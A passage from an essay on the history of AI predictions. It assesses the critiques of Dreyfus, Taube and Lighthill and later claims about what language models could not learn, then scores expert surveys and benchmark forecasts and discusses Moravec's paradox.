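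Dreyfus argued that people avoid these difficulties by using abilities that the programs lacked, such as unconscious skill. Simon had recorded a chess player who first said that he noticed an undefended rook, and only then worked through possible moves. Players consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so he had probably not found the rook by checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the later calculation "counting out". Simon's group assumed that the noticing was also a search, but an unconscious one. Dreyfus asked why the player would ever switch to slow conscious counting if the unconscious search was fast and accurate, and what he would gain by switching if the search was not.

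People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program planned proofs in logic by ignoring minor steps, but the researchers had already sorted its twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones. In Dreyfus's view, that sorting was the part that required insight.

His third ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd, but to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos it might mean a mile away. Listeners make the phrase only as precise as the situation requires. A program that needed an exact meaning for every word would have to settle the context first, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled.

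Context also makes too many facts potentially relevant. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past results, but it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just fought with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, and if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

### How far his claim extended

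Dreyfus's argument was very good as criticism of symbolic AI. Cyc's builders later struggled with the endless exceptions and shifting contexts he had described, and MIT's vision researchers could not write down how people recognise a cup. Dreyfus also wrote that a computer could understand and translate a language only if it was programmed to learn about the world. Language models do learn about the world, though mostly from what people have written about it.

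But Dreyfus also wrote that significant progress on everyday language and recognition "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. He wrote of games such as chess that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". Muehlhauser reads "digital computer" in such passages as loose shorthand for a computer that follows hand-written rules. Some of the text supports this reading, since Dreyfus granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical information processor, and that only experiment could show what faster machines and better programs would achieve. Elsewhere, though, he wrote that digital computers lack tolerance of ambiguity "by definition". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books took him to mean that no computer could conceivably imitate the human abilities he described.

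Judged by his words, the broader claim failed. Dreyfus wrongly assumed that because a computer's basic steps are exact, the concepts in its programs must be exact too. Every multiplication in a neural network is exact, but the network represents a word such as "near" with many numbers at once, and they change with the surrounding sentence. Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, who had suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine whose individual components had no simple, describable function. Neural networks fit that description, but they run on ordinary digital hardware. Only the program and the speed of the chips had to change.

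### The chess game of 1967

Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a sentence from the RAND report: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". According to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. The wording supports him, but the claim itself is doubtful, since the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* reports that MIT students had a program that could beat amateurs by 1962.

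The game is weak evidence of how well machines could play. Greenblatt, quoted by ChessBase, believed that Mac Hack's official rating was 1523, roughly that of a local club player. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, but a chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) thought he was "simply a beginner". His loss has no bearing on what he wrote about language or recognition. It counts slightly against his suggestion that programs were already near their limit, because Greenblatt had made progress with about fifty rules of thumb, an approach that Dreyfus thought had stalled. Deep Blue's victory thirty years later was much stronger evidence.

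The story has also become exaggerated. According to a blog run by CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, Dreyfus believed that a computer could not beat even a child. In 1965 he had reported only that a ten-year-old beat one particular program in 1960.

### Two verdicts on Dreyfus

Papert thought Dreyfus was incompetent on technical matters and wrote that "his facts are almost always wrong". Two of his objections were good. The first was that a human bettor who does not know about the horse's allergy will also lose, so Dreyfus was holding machines to a superhuman standard. The second was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity could do, and capacity turned out to matter enormously.

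But Papert also insisted that there was no stagnation. About a year later, he and Minsky called most past work on scene analysis "rather fruitless".

Later assessments are much more favorable. Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's critique of 1960s methods largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons", and noted that AI researchers hardly answered it and often misrepresented it when they did. He admitted he could not know what he would have thought of it without hindsight. Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" but thought he had pushed them to extremes. They also thought a reader in 1965 would have had good reasons to reject the predictions, since Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting the experts and relied mainly on his own judgement.

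These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Papert mostly attacked the claim about every possible digital computer, while the later writers mostly praised the criticism of the programs that existed at the time. Papert was wrong to ignore that criticism because the argument about all computers was bad.

### Taube and Gödel's theorem

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, attacked AI in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), four years before Dreyfus did. One of his main arguments was that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's rules out machine intelligence. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of formal rules is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, and a machine could check its proofs, then it leaves some true statement unproved. He constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules proved G, G would be false. So rules that never prove anything false cannot prove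 G, which means G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas published a fuller version of the argument the same year. He argued that a machine follows formal rules, so there is a sentence G that it cannot prove. He concluded that a person is not a machine, because a person can see that this G is true.

The argument has several faults:

- A person can see that G is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. A machine can also prove that if its rules are consistent, then G is true. Nobody knows how to establish that a set of rules as complicated as a mind's would be consistent.
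- Muehlhauser notes that Taube never seems to answer an obvious reply. If the brain manages to be intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, a machine might too.
- Armstrong and colleagues identify a hidden assumption, that a real program behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its rules allow. Real programs run out of time. They can also guess and contradict themselves, as people do.
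- According to Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, the theorem has very little to say about the practice of mathematics or computing, and Lucas's argument begs the question.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf mocked this way of arguing in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*. He joked that one could combine a view about what Gödel proved with a philosophical view and get from the impossibility of proving mathematics consistent to the existence of Satan.

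Even if the argument worked, it would not identify any practical task at which machines must fail, so Taube gave engineers nothing to test. Dreyfus, by contrast, told them which kinds of program would have difficulty and why.

### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill's 1973 survey for Britain's Science Research Council was also mainly about methods. He argued that programs that search through possibilities work on small problems but fail on large ones because of a "combinatorial explosion" in the number of possibilities. He thought the successful programs relied on detailed knowledge that people had supplied about one subject. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says the survey was the basis for the government's decision to stop supporting AI research in all but two universities.

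Much of Lighthill's survey described the present rather than predicting the future. He wrote that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at county level, which a BBC timeline later misreported as a forecast that machines would only ever reach that standard. He also defended his view of robots that year in a televised debate on the motion that the general-purpose robot "is a mirage".

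| Field | Lighthill's view in 1973 | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Doubted forecasts of all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and superhuman machines by 2000 | Right about both dates |
| Problem solving and proof | General search methods fail on large problems | Right about those methods, but learned systems now prove new theorems |
| Chess | Masters easily beat the best programs | True then; a program beat the world champion in 1997 |
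| Translation | Much money spent for little useful result | True then; some systems reached expert level on news around 2020 |
| Robots | A general-purpose robot is a mirage | Nobody has built one that can do most physical jobs, but he set no deadline |
| AI as a field | Would split over 25 years, with automation going one way and the study of the brain another | Largely true by 1998, but deep learning has since reunited much of it |

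Lighthill was therefore right about the methods of his time and about the next 25 years. His survey was a poor guide to what was possible in the longer run, because it gave no basis for predicting what would happen once programs learned which possibilities to ignore, as AlphaGo did.

### What language models supposedly could not learn

Sceptics have since made similar claims about machine learning, and several are specific enough to test.

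**Cause and effect.** In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that systems that only find statistical patterns "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection". Observations alone may show that barometers fall before storms, but not whether forcing a barometer's needle down would cause one. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard set of pairs, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which item in each pair causes the other. It was right 97 percent of the time. Its training text may have included some of the answers, but it also did well on questions about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Pearl replied that language models learn from text written by people who already have causal knowledge. His mathematics was correct but did not apply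 to systems that learn from such text.

**Meaning.** Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. When a bear attacks one of them and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2, which gave useless advice. Later models give sensible advice, so the example no longer works as a test. The general claim is harder to score because Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and a speaker's intentions, and Bender does not accept useful answers as evidence of that link.

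**Physical facts nobody writes down.** In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he believed no text explained that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said of a language model trained only on text, "your GPT-5000 or whatever it is, it's never going to learn about this". Within about a year, GPT-3.5 correctly answered what would happen to the object. A model can learn this without any text stating it, because people often write about trays, carts and spilled drinks.

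LeCun has since emphasised the amount of data, estimating in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest models. This difference may explain why robots are still clumsy, but it does not make the claim about the table correct.

**Long answers.** In 2023 LeCun argued that models that write one fragment at a time must go wrong in long answers. If each fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* fragments is correct is

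(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 fragments would be right 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 fragments about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun accepted that training could reduce the error rate but thought the problem would remain. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Newer models often notice a mistake, go back and try again, so the formula does not describe them.

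**Planning in several steps.** Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They tested whether models could plan how to stack blocks in a given order, both in plain terms and in a disguised version that replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones. No ordinary language model solved even 5 percent of the disguised problems, which suggested that the models relied on familiar examples. That September the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 percent of the original problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. The group reported this as a large improvement and classed o1 as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model". In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning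 problems as a well-known conventional planner, though disguising the words still lowered its score.

**New mathematics.** In March 2025 LeCun told the Big Technology podcast that scaling up language models would produce something with a gigantic memory, "not a system that can invent solutions to new problems". Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already published evidence against this in December 2023. They described a system in which a language model proposed short programs and a separate program scored them. The system found a larger solution to a problem about sets of points than mathematicians had known. OpenAI's 2026 proof about fluid flow is much stronger evidence, because the proof was new and could not have been memorized. LeCun can still say that these systems did not come from scale alone, because developers added training in reasoning and automatic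 checking.

Some sceptical claims still stand. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in March 2025 that an artificial Einstein would have to "ask questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask". The best-known mathematical results from AI answer questions that people had already posed. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, listed five things that AI would not do by 2029, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI still can't do the cook's job, but the claim about proofs looks much weaker because AI systems have already translated some difficult ones.

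### Naming a mechanism and a method

The best sceptical claims explained how a particular method would fail. Dreyfus said that programs made of explicit rules would run into endless exceptions, and they did. David Fotland's objection to brute-force search in Go held up too. Researchers could also tell from both claims what to change.

A critic can name a mechanism and still be wrong. In his argument about the table, LeCun assumed that text does not imply what it leaves unsaid, and in his argument about long answers, he assumed that a model cannot correct itself. Pearl had a mathematical result, but he applied it by assuming that a model's data contain only observations. Because LeCun and Pearl stated their reasons, other people could find the faulty assumptions, whereas they had to work out for themselves what Taube had assumed.

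Limiting a claim to one method makes it safer but less useful for predicting dates. Kambhampati's group reasonably treated o1 as a new kind of system, since its developers had trained it differently. But anyone who relied on the group's February claim to predict what AI products could do would have been badly out of date by September. Predicting when a faculty will arrive from such a claim also requires estimating how soon researchers will replace the method. Replacing hand-written rules took decades, while the change that weakened the claim about planning took seven months.

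## How forecasts look when they are counted instead of picked

Two scorecards from the autumn of 2026 give opposite impressions of AI forecasting. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what its editors consider the loudest public predictions about AI. By September they had settled five, and only one had come true. The failures included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A month later, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little, including superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

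Both can be right, because they sampled predictions differently. A prediction usually gets attention by being extreme, so a list of prominent predictions will contain many that fail. Todd relied mostly on questions that organisers had put to whole groups, which included people who expected little to happen.

Famous forecasts are a biased sample in two ways. Someone who thinks a faculty is a century away, or that nobody can know, has little reason to publish a date, so published dates come disproportionately from optimists. Readers then retell the dates that failed. For example, Simon's 1960 forecast is much better known than one published the same year by J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, which Muehlhauser quotes. Licklider cited an Air Force group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military value on their own before 1980. He expected people and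 computers to work as partners for perhaps 15 years before that, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

### Expert panels in 1964 and 1972

The first large attempt to collect forecasts from a group came from RAND. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people in six fields, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these were RAND staff or consultants. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and never meet, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague or a good speaker. It ran for four rounds, about two months apart. The organisers summarised the answers after each round, and in later rounds they asked people far from the majority for their reasons and passed these on to the rest. For most items, each expert gave the year by which the event had an even chance of happening, and the panel's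 forecast was the median of these years.

The science panel's median forecast for "automated language translators" was 1972. The size of the error depends on what the phrase means. Free, rough translation in several languages was available to the public by 1997, which gives an overrun ratio of 33 ÷ 8, or 4.1. Machine translation reached expert level on single sentences of news in 2018, which gives 54 ÷ 8, or 6.8. A separate panel on automation considered a translator "with correct grammar", and the item's place in the panel's list puts its median between 1974 and 1979. The neural systems of about 2016 fit that description best, and they give a ratio between 3.5 and 5.2. A single arrival date of about 2015 is therefore reasonable for grammatical translation but nearly twenty years too late for rough translation.

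The study also covered many technologies that have nothing to do with the mind, so it offers a comparison that lists of AI predictions lack:

| Item | Median date | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing people on the Moon | 1968 to 1970 | 1969 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Automated language translators | 1972 | 1997 or 2018 | 4.1 or 6.8 |
| Power from controlled nuclear fusion | 1986 | Not yet | at least 2.8 |
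| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | Not yet | at least 2.4 |
| Machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | Not before the language models of about 2020 | at least 2.2 |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990 to 2010 | Driverless rides in 2020 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not yet | at least 2.1 |

These items have fairly clear dates and outcomes, but they are not a random sample. Still, they give little reason to think that the experts were worse at forecasting AI than other technology. The forecasts for translation did badly, but so did those for fusion and weather control. The Moon landing differed from the rest because engineers already had a plan, money and a deadline. Gordon and Helmer attributed the space panel's close agreement about events in the next 15 years to a firm timetable.

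The panels were also overconfident. Gordon and Helmer asked three of them to also give the year by which they were 90 percent sure an event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year, so the experts gave only about a 10 percent chance to an overrun ratio above 1.8. For a forecast of 1972, the 90 percent date would be about 1978, when good machine translation was still decades away. At least five of the seven items in the table exceeded 1.8, though some of those errors may share causes.

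Gordon and Helmer acknowledged other faults. Panel membership changed between rounds, some people answered outside their expertise, and many questions were ambiguous. The question about IQ tests began as a vaguer one about machine intelligence, to which at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The median was 1995 after one rewording and 1990 after another. On repeated questions, the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to five eighths of its original width. This shows that the experts came to agree more, but not that they became more accurate.

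RAND's own short retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), is less careful about timing. Bauman counts automated translators among the predictions that came true, without mentioning that they were due in the early 1970s. She also notes that the experts expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100, when it had nearly done so by 2020.

The second early panel was asked directly about human-level machines. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought they would take longer. *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) presented the results in a form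 that Muehlhauser later used.

The first group's forecast had failed by 1992. The second group's had failed by 2022, when no machine could do everything an adult can. Only the most pessimistic group, which was also the largest, did not expect such a machine too soon. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how sure they were, so we can't tell from the survey whether they were overconfident.

Published predictions can misrepresent what a field expects. In the 1972 survey, about 18 of the 67 respondents were in the most optimistic group, which expected success within 20 years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all 18 had published their dates but only 5 of the other 49 had. A later reader would find 23 predictions, 78 percent of them from people who expected success within 20 years, compared with 27 percent of those surveyed. Armstrong and colleagues cite the survey as a sign that experts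 who volunteer predictions may differ from their colleagues.

### Databases of published predictions

Armstrong and his co-authors used the largest collection of this kind. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched online literature from 1950 to 2012 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which said when it would arrive. Over a third of these 95 put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The pattern was the same for experts, for non-experts and for predictions that had already failed.

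The dates also varied widely. Excluding predictions beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence that expert predictions differed from the others. This does not quite show that the experts were no better, because two groups of predictions can be equally spread out and still differ in accuracy, and most of the dates had not yet passed. The database also did not support the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

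Muehlhauser's objection to a related collection is more serious. He found that about 70 percent of its forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read and influence one another, so their predictions are not independent. A graph of the whole collection mostly shows the views of these three groups, though it may look like a survey of sixty years of opinion. Between the first AI scientists and the futurists, from the mid-1970s onwards, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because earlier optimism had visibly failed.

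Forecasters outside AI were similarly optimistic. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by 2000. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that a panel of eight judges later rated about 45 percent of these forecasts accurate. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst.

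Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 percent of the list to come true, though their wording is ambiguous. They also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations with chances of up to about 83 percent, so they must have thought the main list was more likely than that. On this reading, they were overconfident by at least 38 percentage points.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

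A survey of a whole field avoids some of this selection because the organisers choose whom to ask. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. In the first survey, 352 researchers estimated when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and winning at poker.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in 2023. Of the milestones whose timing he could judge, six came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or had not yet happened. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90 percent range. They had been nearly certain that a machine would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, but none had. Their forecast of 2023 for the history essay was exactly right.

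Early and late forecasts balanced out overall, but the direction of the error differed between abilities. The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that progress in games and robotics was slower than the researchers had expected, while progress in language and programming was faster. Adding a few years to every forecast would have improved the ones for games and robotics but made the ones for language and programming worse.

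Grace asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, and about 740 researchers answered. Alexander graded their forecasts in 2023 and found that nine milestones had come earlier than predicted and none later. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because the earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

Eight of the nine milestones came earlier than the 90 percent range, meaning that the researchers had given them less than a 10 percent chance of coming so soon. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect about three such surprises across all 32 milestones, and eight had already happened. Some of the milestones had been reached before the survey. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that was 2027. ChatGPT then reached five more within about three months, though the researchers had expected these to take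 between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. If so, the forecast date should move one year later for every year that passes. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast moved three years later, half of what that habit would produce. The habit would not have hurt accuracy in 2016, when many milestones were about six years away, but it would have hurt it a lot in 2022, when they were only months away or already past.

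Combining the answers also takes judgement. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10 percent chance within ten years. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps leave several choices to the analyst. The headline date depends partly on these choices, so small differences between surveys mean little.

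### Forecasts of test scores

In 2019 the Open Philanthropy Project commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, including benchmark scores, from the forecasting site Metaculus, which weights its users' answers by their past accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) noted where each outcome fell in Metaculus's predicted distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased and well calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on.

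The 69 outcomes as a whole were consistent with this, but only because opposite errors offset each other. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and research papers. They may also have expected slightly too much on economic measures, though that could be chance. Prieto doubted that all these measures were relevant. For example, some questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

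The forecasters were also overconfident when they were too optimistic. With good calibration, only one in five of the outcomes below the median should fall below the tenth percentile, but more than half did. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the tournament provides little evidence about the years that followed.

Forecasters made larger errors in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in 2021. Superforecasters predicted June 2022 scores on two tests: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and MATH, which has problems from competitions for strong school pupils. The superforecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7 percent to 13 percent and thought anything above 20 percent was extremely unlikely, but it reached 50 percent. Steinhardt had expected an even lower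 score than they did.

Steinhardt's forecasts improved quickly. In 2022 he made new ones for the following summer, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. Two good results are weak evidence, but they suggest that quick feedback improves forecasts.

At about the start of 2025, a group called AI Digest asked people to forecast that year's progress. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, helped to review the answers of the 421 people who took part. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI than most people. The table sets their median forecasts beside the 2021 contest and two of Todd's own forecasts:

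| Test | Forecaster | Due | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2021 contest | June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 2021 contest | June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | AI Digest survey | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | AI Digest survey | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | AI Digest survey | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
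| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | AI Digest survey | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | AI Digest survey | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd, 2025 | End of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Todd, 2025 | End of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

Most of the forecasts that missed were too low, but those for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The best score was already 71.7 percent when many people answered, and some argued that companies were competing hard on this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the scale. The arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI's review found no clear reason why the score stopped short of 90 percent. So even on benchmarks, raising every forecast by a fixed amount would have made some of them worse.

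People in the AI Digest survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. A good one-year record of predicting test scores is therefore almost no evidence that someone's date for human-level AI is right.

### Mathematics as a test of forecasts

Forecasters underestimated AI most clearly in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. On average, superforecasters said 2.3 percent and AI experts said 8.6 percent. According to AI Forecast Ledger, a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42. The site's editors counted this as the only high-profile prediction that succeeded.

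FrontierMath shows how much a forecast can depend on who makes it and when. The AI Digest group's median of 40 percent was almost exactly right, partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24 percent already exceeded the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. Those who answered afterwards raised their forecasts sharply. Todd answered months later and was more optimistic than most of his panel, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was still lower than the AI Digest median.

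The surveyed researchers expected AI to take even longer to prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. Their median date was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. AI had proved such theorems by 2026 at the latest, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at most 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2, for the 2016 forecast and 4 ÷ 15, or 0.27, for the 2022 forecast.

The next surveys also covered long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports a median forecast of 27 years in the 2023 survey. In the 2024 survey, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median date was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow solved one of these problems in September 2026, less than two years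 after that survey and in about 6% of the forecast time. That error is proportionally larger than the one in Piet Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go.

A panel that gave probabilities instead of a single date did a little better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20 percent by 2030, and 60 percent by 2040. Todd, who was on the panel, gave 7 percent by the end of 2027.

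A scorer can compare such forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated chance and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81 and one of 50 percent scores 0.25. The panel's median doesn't show that a quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance of success by 2030, while another quarter gave 10 percent or less.

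The case against the forecasters is that MATH, the olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problem were all solved sooner than most of them expected. But these misses should count as fewer than four separate errors, because all four required models to reason through long chains of steps.

### From test scores to practical use and whole faculties

Forecasts of practical use have been wrong in both directions. The AI Digest group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The group started from a revenue figure that was a few months out of date, but this explains only part of the gap, because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. The group also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did.

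Todd's comparison shows a similar mixture. Most forecasters expected AI to help with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it helped with 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months, an overrun ratio between 1 and 3.

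These results come from a short period of unusually fast progress. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, and forecasters who assumed it would fade repeatedly guessed too low. His conclusion is sound for those 18 months, but it does not show that forecasters will still be too pessimistic if progress slows. Many of the forecasts for 2030 have not been resolved yet.

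In these collections, published predictions from the 1950s to the early 1970s were mostly too optimistic, although the 1972 survey suggests that the field as a whole was less so. Forecasts of benchmark scores since about 2021 have mostly been too pessimistic. This change does not prove that the same kind of forecaster went from optimism to pessimism, because the two periods also differ in what people were predicting. The early forecasts concerned broad abilities, while the recent ones mostly concern scores on fixed sets of problems, often only a year ahead.

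Counting forecasts still gives only weak evidence about whole faculties. Many recent forecasts concern human-level AI and are not yet due. *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the LEAP panel's first results, reports that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. A reader objected that this misreports what the experts were asked about the scenarios. The panel repeats its questions, so later readers will be able to see how opinions changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says the panel surveys scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters every month.

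The AI Impacts surveys show how unstable such opinions are. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2016 Grace asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation, which should mean much the same thing, the median answer was 2138.

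## Why the difficulty was misjudged

Forecasters have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, so no single cause can explain all their errors. Researchers and critics have proposed at least seven causes, some for each kind of error. Anyone who knows how a forecast turned out can pick a cause that fits, so each cause needs to be checked against cases where it should have applied but did not.

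### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests with comparatively little trouble, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Most people assume the opposite, that whatever they find easy will be easy for a machine.

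Hans Moravec attributed the misjudgment to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved well have outlived those that did not, so people inherit excellent abilities in both and hardly notice using them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, it feels difficult because people are bad at it, not because it takes much computation. A person doing long division uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If someone could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would be about a million times faster than early computers. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec said that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in thinking that the conscious surface of thought would be enough for full intelligence.

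Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argued that a skill's age makes it hard to copy only if natural selection also strongly rewarded improvements in the skill. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. On Erdil's account, strong selection leaves people nearly equal at a skill, which makes it look easy because people judge difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average. For example, one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, while the efficiency of people's metabolisms never varies that much.

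Erdil also corrected Moravec's view that the brain stores a billion years of experience. By Erdil's estimates, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the connections in a brain hold about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to specify what an adult knows about seeing, though it can specify a very good way of learning it. That fits the history of machine vision, where hand-written rules failed and learned features succeeded.

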